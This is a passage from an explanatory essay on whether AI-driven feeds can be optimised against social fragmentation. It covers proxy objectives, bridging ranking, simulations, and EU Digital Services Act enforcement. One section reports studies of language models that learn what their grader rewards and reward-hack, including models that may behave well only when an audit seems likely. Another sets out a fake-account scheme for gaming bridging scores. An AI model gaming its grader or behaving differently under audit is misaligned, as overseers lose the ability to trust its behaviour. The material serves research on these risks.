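The flattery experiments described earlier came closer, because they measured users' willingness to apologise as well as the chatbot's answers. But to test the effect on society, a company would have to randomise whole towns, as in the earlier example of the local news story. It could give 50 towns a model trained to support common debate and another 50 its usual model, then compare trust, shared news and contact between groups a year later. The trial would be expensive, and the company would probably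 have replaced both models before the results came in.

Developers could not train a model directly on the results of even a successful trial. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer, often millions of them, and the trial would produce 100 results in a year, one for each town. Those results could show which of two finished models was better for the towns, but not which answers had made the difference. To train on them, the developers would need another model that predicts how much harm a single answer will eventually do to a town.

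## Does a society-level objective become one more proxy?

Any objective against social fragmentation has to be turned into a number before software can optimise it, and that number is a proxy. It might come from a classifier that scores posts, a survey, or a judge model that compares answers. Each leaves out part of what people mean by a healthy society, and a system that optimises hard will sacrifice whatever the number leaves out. On this view, a harm score is another imperfect fix, and a riskier one than most, because a mistake in it would affect a whole society and people might not notice it for years.

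Harm scores can also reward a means as if it were an end. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue that reward functions often mix people's final goals with their beliefs about how to reach those goals. For example, people object to insults in a feed partly because they expect insults to damage trust between groups. A system that earns points for removing insults gets the same score whether or not trust recovers.

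### Broad and narrow objectives

Neth presents the problem as a dilemma about utility functions, which give each state of the world a value. A broad utility function depends on enough features of the world that it could plausibly capture what people care about, but nobody can write it down. A narrow one, such as a count of hostile posts, is easy to write down, but maximising it eventually does damage if the features it omits matter enough.

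A feed cannot rank posts by a broad phrase like "less social fragmentation". It can use the rubric that Jia and colleagues gave to GPT-4, but that rubric is narrow, covering eight attitudes and heavily emphasizing tone.

A judge model that applies a principle such as "do what's best for humanity" can respond to thousands of features that nobody listed, so it might seem to escape the dilemma. Neth considers a similar idea, that an AI system could learn people's preferences, and replies that this seems no easier than building a proxy. But he points out that a proxy can cover every feature and still weigh some wrongly. His main argument does not directly apply to such a proxy, because the proxy omits no features that the system could drive to their minimum.

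The difference can be large. Neth defines "ideal proxy loss" as the gap between the best achievable value of the true objective and the value reached by maximising the proxy. The table gives this loss for the four-attribute feed, where the best achievable U is 20. In the last row, an imaginary judge model counts all four attributes but gives community well-being only half its proper weight.

| What the feed maximises | Final U | Ideal proxy loss |
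|---|---|---|
| Revenue and engagement quality | 14.14 | 5.86 |
| The same, plus diversity | 17.32 | 2.68 |
| The judge model's score | 19.41 | 0.59 |

All three are proxies, but the worst loses ten times as much as the best. The objection therefore shows that a harm score will lose something, but not whether it will lose more or less than engagement does. The last row is optimistic because a real judge model also makes errors that an optimiser can exploit.

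### How much information would a safe objective need?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, state the objection mathematically. They study objectives that score outcomes and ignore how the system reached them, which would include an objective to reduce fragmentation. In their model, a system that knows exactly how the world works maximises a fixed proxy, and the result is a catastrophe if it falls below a safety threshold. The threshold is no higher than what an untrained system would achieve, since such a system is useless but too incompetent to do much harm.

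To stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain a minimum amount of information about the true objective:

information needed ≥ D ÷ attainability

D is a Kullback–Leibler divergence that grows as safe outcomes become rarer. Attainability is the highest chance a capable system has of bringing about any one exact outcome it aims for. Suppose, with invented figures, that the true objective is worth 0.5 at the safety threshold and 0.001 when a capable system maximises an arbitrary goal. D is then about 4 bits. If attainability is one in a million, the designers have to supply at least 4 million bits, and if it is one in a billion, at least 4 billion. They need so many because any one safe outcome they describe may turn out to be impossible, so they have to supply a long list of alternatives.

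Four billion bits would fit on a memory stick, but Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far greater, because an outcome in their model is a complete record of everything the system later observes. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

That estimate makes the strong assumption that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. But someone who knows that a riot is bad can guess that a similar riot in the next town is bad too. A second theorem allows for this by sorting outcomes into groups of equal value. If a capable system could reach some member of a given group half the time, the requirement in the example would drop to 8 bits. Marklund and colleagues doubt that grouping helps much, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. Their argument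 is convincing for nearly identical outcomes, but less so for a wide group such as "towns where most people trust their neighbours". However, the outcomes in such a group would not all be equally good. The theorem is therefore a reason to doubt short specifications, but it doesn't show how long an adequate one would have to be.

The same work contains a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' Law. It applies when the objective includes a penalty for moving away from the untrained system's behaviour, much like the penalty for drifting in language-model training. Under a mild condition, for any amount of information, however small, some combination of proxy and penalty strength does better than the untrained system. A crude harm score could therefore be useful if the system optimises it gently. The result does not identify that combination, so designers would still have to find it by trial.

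Today's feeds are also much weaker optimisers than the system in the theorem, because they can only rearrange posts people have already written. The information result is more relevant to future AI systems that act on the world over long periods.

### How people could game a bridging score

Ovadya and Thorburn, who support bridging, ask what "bridging-bait" would look like. If a ranking rewards posts that both political sides like, puppy videos will do well without improving political debate. If it rewards the language of empathy and reasoning, writers can learn to use it. A writer might begin a post with "I've really tried to understand both sides of the school closure" and then invent a fact about the council.

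People could also fake the approval. Take the earlier partisan note, which 90 raters on one side found helpful and 10 on the other did not. Suppose its supporters create 40 accounts that vote like the smaller side on other notes until the software places them on that side. If all 40 then approve the partisan note, that side's average rating rises from 0 to 0.8, and the note's helpfulness term reaches 0.4, the threshold for publication. The attack needs only 40 accounts because the smaller side had so few raters. Platforms already try to detect fake accounts, and Ovadya and Thorburn leave open whether bridging is easier or harder to manipulate than existing rankings.

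People can also sincerely approve of harmful posts. Ovadya and Thorburn point out that people on the left and the right may share a prejudice against a minority, and a post that appeals to it would score well with both.

### How a feed could lower hostility by hiding politics

A feed's harm score can fall without anybody trying to cheat. On the rubric from Jia and colleagues, a recipe or a football result would get the lowest score, since it expresses none of the eight attitudes. If a platform applied the score to a whole feed, the easiest way to lower it would be to show less politics. People in the town from the earlier example would stop seeing insults about the school plan, but they would also stop hearing about the plan.

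Hostility might really fall as a result, but people would lose the shared news that the objective was also supposed to protect. A designer could require a minimum amount of civic news, but would then have to define civic news in a way that publishers could not exploit.

### Models that learn what their grader rewards

Language models add a further problem because they can learn to predict how a grader will score their answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it has learned about the grader's preferences. A model may reward hack without being reward-seeking, for example by skipping difficult software tests out of habit, and a reward-seeking model may behave well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour.

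They measured the tendency by training two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages. One copy learned that graders reward a certain style of code while users prefer the opposite style. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure is:

grader gap = how often the first copy uses the style − how often the second copy does

If the first copy uses the style 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. The grader's and users' preferences need to conflict because a model that had learned only the grader's preference might assume that users share it.

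Højmark and colleagues applied this to several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on, while gaps between other authorities, such as users and the company's leadership, stayed near zero. In one test of honesty, a model had to promise not to use a restricted tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. A late version's honesty depended heavily on whether it had learned that graders reward honesty or task completion, much more than an early version's did.

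The measure also gave the expected results on models with known tendencies. On one coding style, the average gap for the open model gpt-oss-120b rose from 33 to 86 points after other researchers trained it to hack rewards. But the main finding may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes a course project that repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model, before and after similar reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. One small replication can't show why, and the two models may have had very different amounts of training.

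More varied training may also encourage reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for explaining why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more variety favours strategies that work in every environment, such as seeking reward. If a model practises on 100 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind earns reward only there, but predicting what the grader will reward works on all 100. *Physics of RL*, a forum post, reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical toy model in which enough variety lets reward-seeking take over even if it is very rare at the start.

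Training a model against a broad harm requires varied questions, but that variety may encourage the model to learn what the judge rewards. A model that writes whatever its judge considers good for public debate would be hard to distinguish from one whose answers really are good for public debate. This worry is reasonable, but the evidence for it is indirect because nobody has yet tested it for harms to society.

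### Six changes to a simulated social network

*Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) tested whether changes meant to improve public debate could reduce one harm while increasing another. It simulated a network of 500 users, each played by GPT-4o-mini with a biography based on a respondent to an American election survey. At each of 10,000 steps, one user could post about a news story, repost something or follow someone. Users saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts they followed and five popular posts from accounts they didn't follow.

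The researchers ran the unchanged network five times and found three problems:

- Users mostly followed their own side. The average E–I index, which is cross-group follows minus same-group follows, divided by all follows, was −0.84. Only about 8% of follows crossed political lines.
- A few users got most of the attention. The top 10% had 75–80% of all followers. The Gini coefficient for followers, which is 0 for perfect equality and 1 for complete inequality, was 0.83.
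- More partisan users had slightly more followers, with a correlation of 0.11.

They then tried six changes. Four of these altered the posts from strangers, and two hid information.

| Change | What improved | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| Date order | Gini for followers fell to 0.51 | Partisan users gained a larger advantage, and people still followed their own side |
| Fewer heavily reposted posts | Attention became somewhat more equal | No effect on the other two problems |
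| More posts from the other side | Almost nothing | Users still engaged mostly with their own side |
| Posts that score high on empathy and reasoning | Partisan users lost much of their advantage, and the E–I index rose to −0.74 | Attention became slightly less equal |
| Hidden follower and repost counts | Almost nothing | All three problems remained |
| Hidden biographies | Almost nothing | Attention became slightly less equal |

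A designer who measured only inequality of attention would have picked date order, which favoured extreme users more. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may stand out more when popular posts no longer surround them. If the designer had measured only the partisan advantage, they would have picked the bridging rule, which concentrated attention a little further.

The bridging rule's effect on who follows whom is less certain than it appears in the table. One of the five runs of the unchanged network also had an E–I index of −0.74, so the gain is no larger than the variation between runs.

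Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the problems may come less from ranking algorithms than from the structure of social media, where emotional reposts determine who gains followers. They describe their basic network as free of recommendation algorithms, but half the posts each user saw were popular ones from strangers, which is a simple form of engagement ranking. The version that showed posts in date order is better evidence for their conclusion, because users still followed their own side without that ranking.

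### What a simulation can show

A simulation can change everyone's feed at once, which the field trials could not do, and track how the network grows as a result. Researchers can use it to find possible side effects to look for in a real trial, but not to establish how large they would be. Larooij and Törnberg treat their results as upper limits because they made each change stronger than a company plausibly would. But those limits hold only if the simulated users react as real people do, and a language model playing a Republican or a Democrat may produce stereotyped behaviour. Larooij and Törnberg repeated the simulation of the basic network with two other language models and found the same general patterns. They left out whether users would enjoy the altered feeds.

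*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) partly checks its simulation against real behaviour. Its 13,835 simulated users saw real posts from X, and three different ways of promoting verified news all increased their engagement with it. Moving news up the feed had the largest effect. The researchers compared the effect of one method, adding news posts, with results from a study of human users. The effects went in the same direction and were similar in size after allowing for how much news each study had added. This supports using simulations to choose which changes to try first, but it does not show that they can predict trust or hostility, because the outcome was engagement with news.

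### Does a limit avoid the problem?

One reply to the objection is that designers can use a harm score as a constraint, so the system has no reason to push the score to an extreme where it is no longer a good measure of harm.

This helps, but a limit protects only the quantity it constrains. Suppose the four-attribute feed maximises revenue and engagement quality while keeping diversity at 4 or more. Diversity settles at exactly 4 and U at 16.96, which is better than the 14.14 reached with no limit, but community well-being still falls to 0.

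A limit that changes the ranking also creates a reason to cheat. In the earlier example of a feed with a harm limit, the penalty λ eventually moved between 0.48 and 0.84 points per unit of harm. A writer who disguised an insult that carried six units of harm would have gained about 3 to 5 points, easily enough to reach the top. If the limit were so loose that λ stayed at zero, writers would gain nothing by disguising insults, but only because the limit would not affect the ranking.

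Goldilocks' Law and the early-stopping results support limiting optimisation pressure in general. None of the field trials described earlier tested a fixed limit on a harm to society, so the evidence for this reply is mainly theoretical.

### Are broad measures harder to fake?

Broad measures should be harder to game than clicks, because nobody can raise trust across a hundred towns with a misleading thumbnail, the way a creator can get more clicks. If researchers survey a random sample of people, a company mostly has to change how people feel to change the results.

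The August 2026 experiment on ten alignment failures somewhat supports this, because improvements generalised better when the AI agents had to raise their scores on several benchmarks at once. But a feed cannot survey the country before it ranks each post, so it has to predict the survey result from the post. That prediction can overrate puppy videos and polite falsehoods even if the survey is sound.

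Even a real change in people's feelings can be harmful. Ovadya and Thorburn cite a study in which one intervention made people less hostile to the other party but more supportive of violence against it. A system that optimised only for lower hostility would have adopted that intervention.

### Keeping some measures back

Designers can train a system on some measures and keep others for auditing. If the system never optimises the audit measures, a fall in them is a warning that it has begun to game the training measures. Of the four replies, this one has the best evidence. In the August experiment, the improvements held up on an unseen benchmark, and tests on a retrained model's own answers can reveal flaws that a fixed test misses. The audit measures should cover different harms, because inequality and partisan advantage moved in opposite directions in the simulated network.

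An audit measure loses its value if designers keep using it to choose between versions. Suppose a useless change has a 5% chance of passing the audit. If a company tries 20 useless changes, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes, and the company may launch it. Outside auditors could reduce this risk by limiting how often they report results.

Reward-seeking is harder to guard against, because a model that has learned what auditors reward may behave well only when an audit seems likely. In audits of feeds, a steady result could mean that nothing went wrong or that the measure was too insensitive to detect a problem, since many of the survey outcomes in the field trials did not change measurably.

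### Revising the target

The information result applies to an objective that designers fix in advance. Marklund and colleagues expect a system to do better if its objective keeps changing as people learn more. Designers can give feedback on its behaviour, and the system can ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn from its surroundings what people want. Marklund and colleagues leave open when this would be enough to prevent a catastrophe. Neth similarly defends "moving the goalpost" when people discover that a measure fails to capture what they meant.

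Revising an objective has worked when failures show up quickly, as when researchers repaired flawed rewards in simulators. For fragmentation, revision is as slow as ordinary patching, though some parts of the target can be revised faster than others. A company could test a hostility classifier in a week-long trial like the one by Piccardi and colleagues and revise it several times a year, but it could not do the same for a measure of shared news or trust, because these erode slowly.

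Each revision also changes what the system treats as harmful. If a company stops counting angry posts about a wrongful arrest as hostile, it has both corrected its classifier and taken a position on which kinds of anger belong in public debate.

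## Who should decide what counts as a harm to society?

Companies currently make most of the decisions about what counts as a harm to society, and there is no agreed alternative. Users, panels of the public and legislators have each taken some part in deciding, but each group overlooks some harms. The decision is difficult partly because researchers disagree about what counts as a harm. For example, some think hostility between political parties endangers democracy, while others think it often accompanies justified demands for equality.

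### Is hostility between parties the right target?

Stray and colleagues accept that conflict is a normal part of democracy. They think it becomes harmful when strong loyalty to one side combines with hostility to the other, because this reduces trust, makes compromise difficult and can lead to violence. It may also weaken elections as a check on politicians, because people who loathe the opposing party may keep voting for their own candidate even after that candidate ignores a court ruling.

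Kreiss and McGregor (2023), in *A review and provocation*, reply that this account leaves out inequality. When a group with little power demands equal treatment, more powerful groups often resist, and the two sides move further apart. Measured polarisation then rises, even though the country may be growing more democratic. They point out that researchers compare today's United States with a calmer past, when the South was under white authoritarian rule that both main parties generally upheld.

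Critics also object that the usual ratings of affective polarisation leave out what each camp wants, so a racial-justice activist's dislike of white supremacists counts the same as a white supremacist's dislike of racial-justice activists.

Kreiss and McGregor think some polarisation is harmful. They agree that groups have to accept each other's right to exist and to compete in fair elections. They would rather see platforms act against extremism that rejects those rules. That target is easier to justify, but probably no easier to agree on, since most movements say they are defending democracy.

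The evidence that dislike of political opponents leads to anti-democratic attitudes or violence is mixed. Kreiss and McGregor cite work by Broockman and colleagues that questions the link between this dislike, called affective polarisation, and support for anti-democratic norms. They also cite an experiment by Voelkel and colleagues in which reducing polarisation left anti-democratic attitudes unchanged. Stray and colleagues concede in a footnote that some scholars find limited evidence of a link with political violence. Their own trial found no measurable change in support for partisan violence, but this is weak evidence either way, because the fall in dislike was probably too small to affect anything else. Still, a platform that makes its users less hostile should not assume it has made violence less likely.

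### How a cohesion objective could bury a protest

In 2014 a police officer killed Michael Brown, a black teenager, in Ferguson, Missouri. Three activists had created the hashtag Black Lives Matter the year before, and it became the rallying cry of the protests that followed. Kreiss and McGregor credit the movement with advancing police reform and also describe an intense backlash against it.

Suppose a platform had been running the harm limit described earlier, in which a penalty λ rises whenever measured harm exceeds the limit. The platform measures harm by surveying how much the parties' supporters dislike each other, and the limit is 3. In this invented example, a post calling people to a march has an engagement score of 9 and a predicted harm of 3, because the classifier detects its anger. A recipe has an engagement score of 5 and a predicted harm of 0. The backlash pushes measured harm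 up to 5, which is 2 above the limit, so with a step of 0.12, λ rises by 0.24 a week.

| Week | λ | Score of the march post | Score of the recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 6.00 | 5 |
| 2 | 1.24 | 5.28 | 5 |
| 3 | 1.48 | 4.56 | 5 |

By the third week, the recipe ranks above the post about the march, although that post hasn't changed and nobody at the company decided to hide it. The penalty rose because opponents of the march were angry, and a fiercer backlash would have pushed the post down sooner. The system would demote the opponents' insults too, but that doesn't help people who wanted to know about the march.

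Existing classifiers could plausibly make this mistake. The rubric from Jia and colleagues raises a post's harm score for emotion alone, and one of the rankers in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge penalised moral outrage. Bridging-based ranking has a similar problem, since a protest that one side rejects will score poorly even if its cause is just.

If designers counted only threats, slurs and calls for violence as harm, the march post would have a predicted harm of zero and keep its 9 points at any λ. Somebody would still have to draw up the list and decide, for example, whether "abolish the police" is a policy demand or an attack. The researcher Nathan Matias objects to the word "toxicity" partly for this reason. *Platforms, Polarization and Democracy* (2024) quotes his complaint that it has no agreed definition and that people sometimes use it to "avoid hard debates about democratic governance".

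### Leaving it to companies or their users

Facebook made this decision for its users when it demoted posts they called bad for the world, then weakened the change because visits fell. Bernstein and colleagues give two more examples. TikTok has said it wants to be "the last happy corner of the internet", and Meta said amplifying politics was not a goal of its Threads app. Policies like these may well reduce hostility, but they also make it harder for protests to reach people. Companies that make language models write their own norms in much the same way.

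A company can act quickly and has the data to test what it does. However, the people it affects can't vote it out, and some of them don't use the product. Bernstein and colleagues ask whether a single chief executive should be able to decide which of a society's values count for more.

One alternative is to let each user choose a feed. EU law requires the largest platforms to offer at least one way of recommending content that does not rely on profiling the user, and X already has a date-ordered feed. When researchers switched users of Facebook, Instagram and X to date-ordered feeds, affective polarisation did not measurably change.

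Letting people choose their own feeds suits people with different tastes, but it doesn't deal with the harm that one person's choice does to others. In the earlier example of the town and its school plan, each person could choose the feed that was best for them and the town would still be worse off.

### Asking a panel of the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans, selected to be broadly representative, to write principles for a chatbot. Participants proposed statements and voted on each other's through Polis, the consultation tool mentioned earlier. The organisers turned the widely supported statements into a constitution and trained a model on it.

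About half of the public's ideas overlapped with Anthropic's constitution at the time. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's, and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. This is fairly good evidence that ordinary people can write principles that developers can use.

This is much weaker evidence that a panel can settle a dispute, because the organisers dropped statements on which the participants' opinion groups disagreed. These included statements about whether AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights, and a fragmentation objective raises almost the same question. A panel could decide it by majority vote, but then a minority movement would often lose. It is also unclear why a panel of Americans should decide for users in other countries.

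### The Digital Services Act as a constraint

Unlike a panel, a legislature can impose legal duties on companies. The European Union has gone furthest in doing this, with its Digital Services Act. The strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines that 10% of the EU's population visits each month (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). In August 2026 the European Commission, which enforces these duties, added Reddit and Roblox to the list of platforms and ChatGPT to the list of search engines.

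Article 34 requires these companies to assess the "systemic risks" that arise from the design or use of their services, including their algorithms. It lists:

- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on human rights
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being

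The list includes civic discourse, which is close to social fragmentation, though it does not name fragmentation itself. Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against these risks. Verfassungsblog (2026), a legal blog, notes that these measures can include changing the recommender system.

These duties act as a constraint on feeds, so a company may keep maximising engagement as long as it keeps the risks under control. The Act sets no numerical limit on damage to civic discourse, so the company proposes one, an independent auditor checks it, and the Commission can later disagree.

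### How the Commission judges compliance

The first evidence is the annual risk report TikTok wrote in 2025, which *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines. TikTok gave one set of ratings to a whole category of risks that included long use, repeated exposure to similar videos and social comparison. It rated the severity as medium-high and the probability as likely, which produced a medium-high risk before safeguards and a medium risk after them.

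TikTok's main safeguard is software that avoids recommending a run of similar videos on sensitive themes, but the report doesn't say how many similar videos are too many. To support the lower rating, the report cites the number of videos TikTok removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Those figures can't show whether the safeguard works, because the safeguard deals with videos that break no rule. TikTok calculates its own risk rating, which is itself a proxy.

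Companies also choose what to assess. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that three annual reports from X did not assess Grok, the chatbot built into the site. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. In late 2025 and early 2026, people used Grok to make at least 23,000 such images. Self-assessment failed here even though almost everyone agrees about the harm, so it is unlikely to do better on polarisation.

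Auditors provide some check on companies. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that Pornhub again refused to introduce site-wide age checks, and that its auditor rejected its reasons and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. But Scott and Jahangir caution that the risk reports and audits don't establish whether companies are keeping people safe.

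If the Commission is not satisfied, it can investigate and issue a preliminary finding. The company may then see the file and reply, and it can offer binding commitments to change. Otherwise, the Commission may issue a final decision and fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

### Enforcement on recommender design

In February 2026 the Commission issued a preliminary finding against TikTok's addictive design. The Commission wanted TikTok to disable features such as infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommender, according to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA*. It also judged TikTok's time-management tools ineffective because users could easily dismiss them. TikTok called the findings "categorically false", according to Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026). Euronews'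 *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026) reported that the Commission turned to similar features at Meta in July.

The case closest to feed ranking came on 6 November. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which someone who watches videos about sadness, isolation or body image gets more and more of them. The Commission's preliminary view is that TikTok's risk assessment and safeguards were both inadequate. Isola points out that the harm may come from accumulation, even when every video complies with the rules. The Commission is therefore asking about a property of the whole feed, which moderators who check one post at a time would miss.

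These are significant steps, but they concern individual users' health and compulsive use. They don't show whether the Commission could prove that a recommender had damaged civic discourse. That would be harder to prove, because the field trials found small effects or none.

The large fines have also been for other things. Corder (2026) reports in *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine* that AliExpress was fined over unsafe and counterfeit goods, months after Temu was fined €200 million for similar breaches. X was fined €120 million for breaking transparency rules.

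The process is slow compared with the systems it regulates, because a platform can change its ranking many times in the years an investigation can take. The European Commission opened its investigation into Meta in April 2024 and issued its preliminary finding on scam advertisements, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), on 3 December 2026.

### What if a government treats dissent as the harm?

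A government that wanted to silence its critics could use a cohesion objective to do so. It could class strikes and marches as threats to public security and require platforms to rank posts about them lower. People notice when a post disappears, but may never learn that one was ranked too low for anyone to see.

A score for harm to society might make censorship look beneficial. If the objective included trust in government, hiding a report about corruption could improve the score. People in a country where nobody dares to criticise the authorities might also report little hostility. A government that wanted to divide a rival country could reverse the sign of the same score and promote whatever splits people most.

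The Digital Services Act has some protection against this. Companies must assess risks to human rights, among other harms, and can challenge the Commission's decisions in court. Peers also describes the threshold for banning a platform as very high. These safeguards depend on independent courts, so copying the Act's broad wording would be dangerous in a country without such courts.

Designers can reduce the danger too, by leaving trust in government out of the objective and measuring only how citizens regard one another. They can also penalise threats and incitement instead of anger.

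Governments can also press for less enforcement. Vergnolle describes the US administration putting intense pressure on Europe to scale back enforcement of the Act. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government would join X's attempt to overturn its fine.

### Are engagement objectives any more neutral?

Supporters of societal objectives, such as Bernstein and colleagues, reply that present feeds already favour some values over others, often without anyone examining the choice. Ranking by engagement can also hide news of a protest. During the Ferguson protests, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci noticed that her Twitter feed, then in date order, was full of the news, while Facebook's algorithm mostly showed her videos of people tipping iced water over themselves for charity. This was one person's observation, but it is consistent with ranking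 by engagement, since few people "like" a post about a killing.

The reply convincingly rebuts the view that a company stays out of politics by counting clicks, but it doesn't show that a cohesion objective would treat protests better. Unlike engagement ranking, a cohesion objective also needs a classifier that labels political speech as good or bad for society, and a government can put pressure on whoever controls those labels.

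One advantage of explicit labels is that, if the company publishes them, researchers could run the classifier on leaflets and speeches from the civil rights movement and count how many it would have demoted.
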